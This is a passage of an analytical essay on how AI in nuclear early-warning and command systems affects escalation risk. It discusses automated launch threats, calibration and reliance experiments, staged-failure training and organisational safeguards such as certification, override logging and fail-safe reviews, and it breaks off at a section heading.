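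Leaders' distrust of their warning system can make war more likely before any missiles are launched, if a rival learns that they ignore warnings and concludes that a surprise attack would work. Ignoring a real warning doesn't itself start the war, because the missiles are already on their way. Distrust also makes a mistaken launch less likely, so its overall effect depends on whether the state faces a greater risk of deliberate attack or of false alarms.

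No leader has launched nuclear missiles after rejecting a correct "no attack" reading, so this route to escalation is also theoretical. An adviser could interrupt it by asking for evidence that the system has failed, rather than treating the lack of an alarm as suspicious in itself.

### Fear of a rival's machines

Beliefs about the rival's system also matter. The Soviet Perimeter system shows how the same automation can reassure its owner and alarm an enemy. It used sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and if it lost contact with the military leadership, it gave duty officers in a bunker the authority to launch. Horowitz and colleagues cite former Soviet officers who said its purpose was to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning. The leaders could wait, because retaliation would follow even if they died. An American who learned about Perimeter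 might have worried more about what would happen if its sensors failed.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to a more extreme form of automation. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version, President Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. American and British intelligence agencies confirm in this version that Russia has turned the AI system on.

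The surveys covered 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 MPs in October 2024. Each citizen read one version of the threat. Because there were so few MPs, each of them read both versions, in random order. The table uses the MPs' results from the 2025 version of the paper.

| Effect of automating the threat | Citizens, first survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|
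| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Up 12.3 percentage points | No significant change (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to cross the line | "Strongly opposed" rose from 10.9% to 20% | Support fell by about 9 percentage points |
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake | Up more than 13 percentage points | No significant change (28.2% against 26.3%) |

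The second survey of citizens used softer wording that did not say the computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises the study as finding that automated threats were more credible. That is accurate for the citizens, but the MPs did not think the automated threat was significantly more likely to lead to nuclear use.

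Oddly, the MPs became more willing to back down even though they did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from an automated threat. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Backing down may avoid a war in the immediate crisis, but if automated threats work, governments have a reason to automate nuclear launch. A false alarm would then be much more dangerous, because missiles could be launched without a person first judging the alarm to be real. The experiment does not show whether fear of a rival's automated launch system makes people want to strike first, since it asked about defending Estonia, not about attacking Russia's nuclear forces. It also tested automated launch, so it is only indirect evidence about a rival that uses AI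 to analyse warnings but leaves the launch decision to people.

A real government might struggle to make such a threat convincing. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation is mostly software, which is hard to demonstrate before a crisis. They compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see.

### Why better warning could make war less likely

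The opposing argument is that AI could make escalation less likely. People make mistakes without AI, and the warning systems of 1979 and 1983 were poor. Better software could reduce both kinds of error, identify objects sooner to give leaders more time, or reassure them that a rival's forces are behaving normally. Horowitz and colleagues add that good decision-support systems could make surprise attacks less feasible, which reduces the incentive to strike first.

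Schelling's model supports that last point. Let R be the probability that a state's warning system identifies an attack in time to prevent surprise. If both sides have equally good systems and surprise is the only way to win, each prefers peace as long as the chance that the other attacks is below 1 − h × (1 − R). With h at 0.5, this limit rises from 50 per cent with no warning to 95 per cent with R at 0.9. Each side therefore benefits when the *other* side's warning system improves, provided that false alarms do not increase too much.

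A system that has more accidents can even lower the risk of war. Schelling argued that even if keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air makes accidents more likely, it protects them from a surprise attack on their bases, so leaders have less reason to launch in a hurry. By the same reasoning, AI could introduce some new errors and still make war less likely if it gave leaders enough confidence to wait.

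Militaries also have strong reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues expect that knowledge of automation bias will discourage most nuclear-armed states from automating warning and command much further. They make exceptions for software that helps people catch false alarms and for states that fear losing their ability to retaliate. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to account.

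Finding a mobile missile is also much easier than destroying it. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during a 30-minute missile flight, so it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 1,200 square kilometres when the warhead arrives. Roads and terrain would limit where it could go, and missiles fired from nearby would arrive sooner. Even so, the attacker would have to track every launcher until the last moment and hit all of them at about the same time. Submarines are even harder to destroy, because the attacker must first find them underwater.

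Finally, a state with secure retaliatory forces doesn't have to act on a warning. Schelling argued that this also reassures its rival, which knows the state can wait and is therefore less afraid of a hasty attack. There is some historical support for the optimists too. A 1995 article by Dan Reiter, cited by Horowitz and colleagues, is subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen".

I find this case persuasive for a state that has well-hidden submarines and leaders who use the extra minutes to think, but much weaker for a state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike.

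### Which states are most exposed?

These judgements come from what is publicly known about each state's forces and geography, and they are not measurements of risk.

| Route | Where it is most plausible | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral of alerts | India and Pakistan; the United States and Russia | The first pair are neighbours with little warning time, and the second watch each other closely and can launch quickly |
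| Weaker checking | The United States, and perhaps Russia | Long experience with large automated warning systems can encourage complacency |
| False confidence in tracking | The United States as the tracker; North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps China as the states that fear it | The weaker states rely heavily on launchers that an enemy could try to find |
| Deception | Any state that depends on a few shared sensors or programs | An attacker has fewer things to corrupt |
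| Too little trust | States with new or incomplete warning systems | Leaders have good reasons to doubt a quiet screen |

Schwartz and Horowitz cite an estimate that China's arsenal will grow from roughly 600 nuclear warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. A larger arsenal would be harder to destroy, so Chinese leaders should have less reason to fear having their weapons tracked. But China is also building a new early-warning system, and it may have to learn how far to trust that system while adopting a faster launch posture. A speaker in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) can imagine AI destabilising nuclear command early on, before people understand how to use it.

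The United States probably has the best tracking technology, and its submarines give it little need to act on a warning. But if American leaders feel safe enough to press hard in a crisis, a weaker opponent may fear for its launchers and prepare to fire on warning. The greatest danger to the United States could then be a false alarm in the opponent's warning centre, however carefully American officers check their own warnings.

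## Which training and display methods bring confidence into line with performance?

Engineers and commanders can try to correct misplaced trust by changing the software's probabilities, the screen that displays them, the procedure for combining them with human judgement, or the training people receive. The evidence comes from settings other than nuclear warning, mostly tests of image-recognition models, online experiments with members of the public, and medical and naval research. Any method also has to work during a missile alarm, when warning teams may have about three minutes to report their confidence in an event that has never happened.

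### Does "90 per cent" mean 90 per cent?

Engineers check a model's stated probabilities with a reliability diagram. They group past alerts by stated probability and plot each group's probability against the share of its alerts that proved correct. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. If only 70 of 100 alerts labelled 90 per cent prove correct, the stated probability was 20 percentage points too high for that group.

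Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

calibration error = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |share correct − stated probability|

The table applies this to 1,000 invented alerts.

| Stated probability of a missile | Alerts | Real missiles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points |
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 5 points |
| 10% | 700 | 70 | 0 points |

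The average error is only 3 points because most alerts are in the group that nobody would act on. Including quiet days in the average hides the problem further. If alarms occur on one day in 1,000, a 20-point gap on those days adds 0.02 points to the average.

The figure has other weaknesses. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), it depends on how engineers draw the groups, and a model that gives the same answer every time can score well. A warning system that put the chance of attack at one in a million every day might be perfectly calibrated but useless. The paper therefore relies mainly on measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). A model's Brier score improves when it separates true cases from false ones, as well as when its probabilities are better calibrated. But the Brier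 score is an average, so testers of a warning system should report the results for alarms separately.

A stated probability also depends on how common attacks were in the test data. Suppose engineers calibrate a model on simulated cases, half of which are attacks. A reading of "90 per cent" then means that the evidence is nine times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm. In a crisis with a base rate of one attack in 1,000 days, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9 per cent. An officer who believed the 90 per cent figure would overestimate the chance of an attack by a factor of about 100, even though the model had passed its calibration test.

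### Correcting the numbers

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no answer, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. A T of 2.6 turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 2.3 to 1, so an alert labelled 90 per cent is relabelled about 70 per cent, and one labelled 99 per cent is relabelled about 85 per cent. Engineers choose T in advance from cases with known answers, so the correction takes no time during an alarm. However, it leaves alerts ranked in the same order of confidence, so it cannot separate a true alert from a false one with the same score.

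Rescaling can also make confidence less reliable when conditions change. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections helped on familiar and mildly corrupted images, but under severe changes they could make the probabilities worse than the uncorrected ones. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026), researchers chose T on one collection of chest X-rays and applied it to another. The models' confidence in their wrong answers rose in all four comparisons. The chosen values of T were below 1, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 100 per cent. The average calibration error changed little and in no consistent direction, so it would not have revealed the problem.

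The test closest to early warning used satellite and aerial photographs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 models on four sets of images, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur. On clear images, the models' average calibration error was about 3 to 4 points. Under moderate cloud, it exceeded 20 points for all but one model, and average accuracy fell from 84 to 34 per cent. With cloud over almost the whole image, the models were right 15 per cent of the time and still overconfident. The models with the best calibration on clear images were not reliably the best under cloud, so a government could not choose a system based on its results on clear images.

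Neither temperature scaling nor deep ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, fixed this. A third method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues also tested abstention, in which the model's least confident cases go to a person. That failed too, because the model gave many wrong answers with high confidence, so they never reached the person. The models classified land use and scenery, not missiles, and the clouds were artificial. Still, cloud is an ordinary problem for satellites, and a nuclear attack would probably change the data much more.

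### Sets of answers and flags for unfamiliar data

Conformal prediction lets software give a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee that the set includes the correct answer in, say, 95 per cent of cases. Engineers take 999 cases with known answers and score each one as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 950th as the cut-off. If that score is 0.8, the software lists every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 20 per cent. A heat source that the model rates as 55 per cent missile, 30 per cent wildfire and 15 per cent sunlight would produce the set "missile or wildfire".

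Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested these sets on people recruited online, who identified objects in photographs, emotions in comments and types of name in sentences. The main experiment had 450 participants and two follow-ups had another 150. On all three tasks, people who saw conformal sets were more accurate than people who always saw the model's top three answers. On the emotion task, they got 59 per cent right, against 55 per cent. They were not consistently faster.

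Participants also chose an answer from the set about as often as they should have, doing so 95 per cent of the time where the stated guarantee was 94 per cent. This may not reflect calibrated trust, because people who worked out the right answer alone would also have chosen from the set at about that rate. On two of the three tasks, people with help were less accurate than the model alone.

Conformal prediction's guarantee is an average over all cases, so it is nearly useless for a very rare event. If an attack comes once in a million days, software that lists only "no attack" every day meets a 99.9 per cent guarantee and misses the attack. Engineers could set a separate cut-off for attacks, but by the method's formula a 99 per cent guarantee would need at least 99 real examples. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and an enemy has good reason to make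 an attack look different. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the connection between such guarantees and what decision-makers want is unclear. A president deciding whether an attack is at least 90 per cent likely needs a probability, which the set "attack or no attack" does not provide.

Another method is to flag data unlike anything in the training set. Lehmann and colleagues describe a detector called TARDIS, which looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal calculations. Its developers tested it on 17 kinds of change in satellite images. A flag takes almost no time to read, and the detector needs no examples of attacks. But a large attack would also differ from the training data. If the flag appears in 95 per cent of real attacks and 95 per cent of false alarms, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it should not change anyone's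 estimate of whether missiles are coming. The flag is still a reason for the officer to rely less on the model's probability and look for other evidence. Horowitz and colleagues expect that machine learning could, at best, show that an adversary's behaviour was abnormal, since there are no data on what precedes a nuclear attack.

### What people do with a well-calibrated probability

Even a well-calibrated probability is useful only if people respond to it sensibly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested how people respond in two online experiments in 2024, in which Americans judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access. The researchers calibrated its probabilities on nearly 42,000 statements with known answers, told participants that they were calibrated and checked that participants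 understood. Participants could search the web, earned money for accuracy and saw the correct answer after each statement. In the first experiment they took about 47 seconds per statement, a pace not far from that of a warning centre.

Participants made too little use of the AI. When it gave a statement less than a 33 per cent or more than a 69 per cent chance of being true, they would have done better to copy it. Between those values, they did better using their own judgement. When the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, they were right 62 per cent of the time, while copying it would have been no better than guessing.

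They also worked less when the AI seemed sure, spending about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100 per cent than when it gave 50 per cent. People can therefore give a machine's advice too little weight and still put in less effort because of it. This had only a modest effect on accuracy here, but a warning officer who did the same would check a false alarm least carefully when it looked most convincing.

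The second experiment compared five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide after seeing one of three broad levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, and people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% |

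The AI alone would have scored 73.3 per cent, slightly more than people who could see its exact probability. The August 2026 revision of the paper estimates that people using GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading model, would get 83.0 per cent right if they responded as the 2024 participants did, against 86.4 per cent for the AI alone. People therefore lose more accuracy by under-using the advice as the AI improves.

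Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about worked best, but that result does not transfer well to missile warning. The researchers could check the AI's confidence against thousands of known answers, and a mistake cost a participant only a 35-cent bonus and slightly reduced their chance of winning $20. In a warning centre, the same arrangement would let software dismiss a heat source without anyone looking at it, so it could hide a real attack.

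Agarwal and colleagues also concluded that people under-used the AI mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and that distrust of the AI played little part. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the statements that participants called certainly true were false. Correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, and correcting neglect of the AI by only 0.1.

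An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse. Both studies fitted a model in which people multiply the logarithm of the odds from each source by a weight, which should be about 1 for independent evidence. Radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's 0.26, so they treated an AI's 90 per cent confidence as roughly 64 per cent. The fact-checkers' weights were 1.6 and 0.8, so they treated an AI's 90 per cent as about 85 per cent, but also inflated their own 75 per cent to about 85. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite. Warning officers are professionals, but hardly anyone has practised recognising a real attack, so it is unclear which group they would resemble.

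### What the screen should show

During Stanislav Petrov's false alarm in 1983, a siren sounded and a large red screen showed "launch" and "missile strike". Horowitz and colleagues argue that a system that displayed what it had measured, in this case a "flash", would reduce automation bias. That word would have been accurate whether the light came from a missile or the sun.

The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that a person must also interpret the data. A trained officer could probably do that within three minutes for a few flashes, but not for hundreds. A head of government who heard only "five flashes" would have to ask somebody what they meant. The method therefore suits the warning centre better than the president's briefing. A screen could also show the reading first, with the software's interpretation and the most likely innocent explanation beneath it.

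Displaying the sensor's measurement is one of the few methods that doesn't depend on data about past attacks, since a sensor can measure heat correctly even if nobody has seen a nuclear attack. But the case for it rests on reasoning from Petrov's alarm, and it may be harder to apply to machine learning, because a network that combines thousands of readings has no single measurement to display.

A graded alarm conveys more information than a yes-or-no alarm. In the fact-checking experiment, three levels worked as well as exact probabilities, which is encouraging for warning teams that report no, medium or high confidence. Participants saw the levels as numbers (24, 57 and 81 per cent), so the experiment did not test coloured lights or words. The top level covered every statement that the AI rated at 68 per cent or more. Such a broad level loses little when people only need to judge whether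 a statement is more likely true than false, but it would not show whether a launch threshold of 90 per cent had been met. The levels should therefore be set to match the thresholds for the decisions that depend on them.

Software that writes summaries for leaders can also express doubt in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. The phrase should appear only when a summary is more likely to be wrong, because readers will probably learn to ignore it if it appears in every summary.

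Explanations have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews earlier experiments and reports that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. But *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are particularly likely to become complacent about a reliable machine when nobody explains its behaviour.

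A useful explanation would point a warning officer to something they can check in seconds, such as "the satellite reports missiles but the radar covering their path reports none". A fluent paragraph about why the pattern resembles an attack takes longer to read and gives the officer nothing to check it against. As with the Israeli targeting experiments, greater acceptance of the AI's advice would not by itself show that the explanation had helped.

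### Who judges first?

Some procedures force people to think before they accept a machine's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to name an alternative. With AI, people may have to record their own answer before they see the machine's, or say why the machine might be wrong. In an earlier experiment the paper describes, people who had to consider why the AI might be wrong over-relied on it less often than people who only saw explanations. But they tended to find the most effective steps frustrating and cumbersome.

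The method does not always work. *AI Watchdog* reports that forcing steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. It also reports that three such steps failed in a study of 373 people assessing whether psychiatric patients might become violent, especially among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the aircraft experiments, cadets and civilians also answered before they saw any advice, yet some automation bias remained.

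In a warning centre, the alarm itself reveals the software's conclusion. In a hypothetical alternative, the software would call officers to look at a reading without showing its conclusion, and would do the same for harmless launches. Officers would then have to judge the data each time, because a call alone would not mean that the software suspected an attack. They could record "missile, probably a test" in a few seconds, and the recorded answers would show how good their judgement was. This would work only if officers could see the sensor data.

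Making a judgement before seeing the AI's could worsen overconfidence in people who already overrate their own judgement, because they may defend an answer once they have committed to it. The fact-checkers saw the AI's probability before reaching their own view and still gave their own evidence too much weight. A formula that combines the person's answer with the AI's could avoid this problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that such a formula would have been right 75.3 per cent of the time, two percentage points more than the participants. But they estimated the formula from tens of thousands of judgements with known answers, which no warning centre could collect for attacks.

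A second person's check helps only if that person can make different mistakes. The fact-checkers' unaided judgements correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20), which helps explain why they could improve on the AI's judgements when its confidence was low. Two officers reading the same fused score would be much less independent. The second officer should ideally see data that bypass the software, as American officers did in 1979 and 1980, and should answer before hearing the first officer's judgement. This adds little delay if the two work at the same time.

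Commanders could also withhold advice or make it less precise so that people keep making an effort. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a setting where more precise AI advice reduced effort by nearly 40 per cent, and people did better with less precise advice. In the fact-checking experiment, however, the loss of effort was too small to justify withholding any advice. A warning centre could reasonably withhold the software's answer on a sample of routine launches to keep officers in practice, but withholding it during a possible attack would be hard to defend.

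Agarwal and colleagues also consider exaggerating the AI's probabilities to offset people's tendency to under-use them. They note that the benefit may wear off once people learn that the numbers are not calibrated. In nuclear warning, a leader might also see the exaggerated number and take it literally.

### Practising with failures

Trainers can show people how a machine fails before those people rely on it. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants played a naval commander looking for mines in sonar images. Before they used the recognition software, the experimenter explained that its false-alarm rate could change, then showed them a mine it had found, a mine it had missed, a false alarm and a harmless object it had correctly rejected. A warning officer could be given the same introduction in under an hour, though the found and missed attacks would have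 to be simulated.

Staged failures go further by having the software make mistakes during an exercise. Horowitz and colleagues report that Patriot air-defence crews now train on scenarios like the 2003 incidents in which the system shot down friendly aircraft. This shows that the US Army took the problem seriously, but not that the training works. The best evidence that exposure to failure matters in nuclear decisions is still the small student experiment, which tested only a false warning.

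Exercises should include simulated attacks as well as false alarms, in an order the crew cannot predict. If every staged alarm is false, an officer who rejects them all gets a perfect score. The mistakes should also resemble those the software is likely to make. *Transparent systems, opaque results* used a ship-navigation aid programmed to make more errors on harder problems, a pattern the paper describes as highly plausible for imperfect automation in the real world. Crews who see only random errors may learn to be equally suspicious of easy and difficult cases.

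A few exercises are weak evidence of a crew's reliability. An officer who accepts one false alarm in ten as real has a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten staged false alarms without a mistake, and about a 4 per cent chance of getting through thirty. Running thirty is feasible on a simulator. Using the live system would be more realistic but dangerous, as NORAD discovered in 1979 when test data appeared on its operational screens.

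Staged failures cannot reveal errors that nobody has imagined, such as the false alarm that the moonrise triggered on the Greenland radar, but they can teach officers what to do when the evidence conflicts. That skill may carry over to new kinds of error. Officers have to learn it before an alarm, since three minutes is too short to teach it. They probably also need to practice it regularly, because people grow complacent about machines that almost never fail.

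Simple feedback on people's own accuracy may not be enough to correct overconfidence. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after each of 30 or 40 statements, but this made little difference to how accurately they used the AI's probabilities. A reliability diagram of the person's own judgements might work better, because it shows a pattern that is hard to see from single answers. An officer could learn, for instance, that only 84 per cent of the launches he or she had called "certain" to be harmless tests were in fact tests. People who behave like the radiologists would instead need a record of how often the machine was right when they overruled it. Trainers should find out which mistake their officers make before choosing the feedback.

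The evidence is weakest for training senior leaders. Kahn and colleagues note that the Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train people who "use or approve the use of" such systems. A president could fit that description, but rarely has time for repeated practice. A leader who did one exercise a year for four years and judged each alarm by tossing a coin would have about a 6 per cent chance of being right every time. Four exercises are too few to measure a leader's calibration or to improve it much.

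Training could still teach leaders to ask what the sensors measured, whether a different kind of sensor has confirmed it, and whether the software flagged the data as unfamiliar. One exercise should have the warning system show no attack while advisers insist that one is coming, because leaders who have practised only with false alarms have never had to trust a system that shows no attack.

### Fewer mistakes, or just fewer acceptances?

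Almost any method that makes people more suspicious will reduce the number of false alarms they accept, but it may also make them reject true alarms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance that accounts for both errors: people's "ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination".

The table compares three invented officers during a crisis in which an alarm is 50 per cent likely to be real.

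| Officer | Accepts true alarms | Accepts false alarms | Chance of attack if the officer accepts | Chance of attack if the officer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 98% | 80% | 55% | 9% |
| Suspicious of everything | 49% | 40% | 55% | 46% |
| Able to check | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

The suspicious officer accepts half as many false alarms as the trusting one, so an experiment that measured only over-reliance would appear successful. But the suspicious officer's acceptance is no stronger evidence of an attack, because both officers are about 1.2 times as likely to accept a true alarm as a false one. The suspicious officer's rejection is much weaker evidence against an attack than the trusting officer's, and a leader who hears it should still think an attack almost as likely as not. The third officer's judgement is useful whether they accept or reject the alarm.

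Unexplained staged failures and general warnings about automation bias may produce officers of the second kind. Methods that give people something to check, such as the raw reading, a second sensor or an explanation they can verify in seconds, are more likely to produce the third kind. Forcing people to judge first could produce either, depending on whether they have good evidence.

Officers also have to decide whether to trust the system when it reports no attack, so trainers should measure, for every method, how often officers accept true alarms, false alarms, correct reports of no attack and mistaken reports of no attack. They can measure the rates for false alarms and correct reports of no attack partly from ordinary operations. The rates for true alarms and mistaken reports of no attack will always come from simulations, and officers, like software, may score well by learning the simulator's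 quirks.

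## What can organisations and rival governments do?

Training helps a warning officer only if other people have made sensible choices about when the software enters service, what other data the officer can see and who may contradict the software. A government can make those choices alone, but other measures, such as giving notice of missile launches, need a rival's cooperation. The evidence on both kinds of measure consists mostly of proposals, Cold War precedents and calculations, plus one workshop. No experiment has compared warning centres that adopted these measures with centres that did not.

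### Before a new system has any authority

Certification means that someone independent of the developer states in writing what a system may be used for. A useful certificate would list the software version, the test conditions and the number of cases behind each error rate, so that nobody could pass a figure such as "99 per cent detection" up the chain of command without the conditions attached. It should lapse whenever engineers retrain the model. To renew it, testers could run the same archive of sensor data through the old and new versions and examine every reading on which the results differ. If 400 readings out of a million differ, people can check them all. This method quickly finds what has changed, but it cannot find errors that both versions share.

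The next step is parallel running, in which the new system receives live data and records its answers while the old system stays in charge. As noted earlier, an uneventful American shift involves six to twenty missiles, so even one shift a day would test the new system on at least 2,190 launches a year. If it missed none, testers could reject any miss rate above about 0.14 per cent for launches of that kind. A year without a false alarm would rule out only false-alarm rates above about one day in 120. A trial of any length would not show how the system responds to a large attack.

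Watch officers should not see the new system's answers during the trial, because the answers would probably influence them whatever authority the rules give it. Data should flow only one way, into the new system, to prevent a repeat of NORAD's 1979 false alarm. Commanders should decide beforehand which results would end the trial and which would send the software back to its developers. Otherwise, an apparent success in an unrelated war could persuade them to cut the trial short, much as the 1991 Gulf War led the US Army to loosen its restrictions on Patriot.

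### Keeping a second opinion

Officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by looking at sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) recommends that decision-makers always be able to check an AI's conclusions against independent sources in the same way, and that the warning system still work if the AI fails. It also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data.

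Using several algorithms reduces false alarms much less if the algorithms share even a few mistakes. Suppose three of them each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the system reports an attack only when at least two agree. If their errors were independent, the system would give a false report about once in 330,000 days. But if a tenth of each algorithm's false alarms come from something that fools all three, such as an unusual reflection, it would give one about once in 10,000 days, which is still a tenth as often as a single algorithm would. Showing officers the sensor readings directly would guard against some of the remaining errors, provided that the officers regularly practise with the AI switched off.

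Someone also has to be willing to use the second channel. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a European Leadership Network workshop where groups played through the same nuclear crisis three times. The second round added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept those and added warnings at points where bias might enter. Participants noted that hierarchical cultures can silence dissent, and that confident speakers often shaped decisions more than the data did. One said that "the AI gave us confidence", while another complained of not knowing what the model was optimising for. The rounds came in a fixed order, so practice could explain any improvement in the third.

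A warning centre could assign one officer on each shift to look for reasons the software may be wrong, and give that officer separate data and the right to attach a dissent to the report. The officer should question the software when it reports no threat as well as when it raises an alarm.

A veto would be a bigger step. Suppose a sceptic with a veto blocked 90 per cent of false alarms but also 10 per cent of true ones, with errors independent of the satellite's. In the earlier crisis example, an alarm the sceptic let through would be about 90 per cent likely to be true, up from 50 per cent, but the share of real attacks reported would fall from 99 to 89 per cent. A state with well-hidden submarines could easily accept that trade-off. A state that fears losing its missiles in their silos might not, and would probably prefer a recorded dissent to a veto.

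Commanders can log overrides, the cases where officers reject the software's answer, to see whether human checking still works. But the number of overrides is misleading by itself. Suppose the software misclassifies 100 of 10,000 routine launches every year, and officers catch 80 of the mistakes in the first year and 40 in the second. The fall in overrides would look like better software, even though uncaught errors had risen from 20 to 60. To notice this, reviewers would also have to check a sample of the answers officers accepted. In a random sample of 1,000, they would expect to find about two errors in the first year and six in the second. The reviewers should work outside the command that runs the centre. Commanders should not punish honest overrides that turn out to be wrong, because officers would soon stop overriding the software.

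### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review examines the whole nuclear system instead of one program. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Isabelle Williams, Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review meant to minimise the chance of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022.

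Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, namely that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She also argues that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

Reviewers would have to look beyond the equipment that governments officially call nuclear. The Arms Control Association warns that if conventional and nuclear command systems are combined, misconfigured software meant mainly for conventional forces could lead to accidental nuclear use. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, repeats his warning about AI outside the nuclear system that shapes commanders' beliefs. To address these risks, reviewers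 would trace the sources of a warning assessment back through every program that had filtered, translated or summarised them.

A review every five or ten years cannot keep up with software that changes every year, but certification and logs could cover the period between reviews. A big advantage of reviews is that a government does not have to reveal anything to a rival or wait for its agreement, so even a state that worries about its retaliatory forces could hold one in secret. Other states would then have to take its word that the review was honest, or that it took place at all.

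### Making human control operational

Governments continue to pledge human control over nuclear weapons. In its national report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia wrote that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Like the earlier pledges, this statement does not specify what a person must be able to do. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (*Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad political principle into "operational safeguards".

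An operational safeguard would replace the claim that "humans are in control" with something an inspector could check is in place. The examples below illustrate the idea.

| Possible requirement | Could the state's own reviewers check it? | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person must authorise every launch | Yes, from equipment, procedures and exercises | No, except by trusting documents and demonstrations |
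| Officers can see readings that bypass the AI | Yes, by visiting the warning centre | Only during a visit, and the screens could change afterwards |
| Officers have a minimum time to assess an alarm | Yes, from exercise logs | No |
| Crews reject staged false alarms and accept staged attacks at a set rate | Yes, on a simulator | Only if it could observe the exercise |
| The chance of an accidental launch stays below a set figure | Only with a model full of estimates | No |

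The last requirement is a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, which an article in War on the Rocks proposes on the grounds that promises of human oversight are not enough. With a numerical limit, governments could no longer treat an officer's signature as proof of safety. But if the limit were one accidental launch in 100,000 years, showing from experience with 95 per cent confidence that a system met it would take about 300,000 years without an accidental launch. Analysts would instead have to estimate the probability from the parts of the system, partly by guessing how officers and leaders would behave in a crisis. The estimates could still help compare two designs, since some of the same guesses would affect both.

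Governments can check most of these requirements in their own systems but hardly any in a rival's, which is a reason to adopt them as national rules first. It would still help if rivals agreed on what the terms mean. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that two countries cannot use the same language to justify different levels of autonomy. As Williams points out, such a definition would have to cover people who have so little time that they must rely on the AI.

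### What rivals would have to reveal

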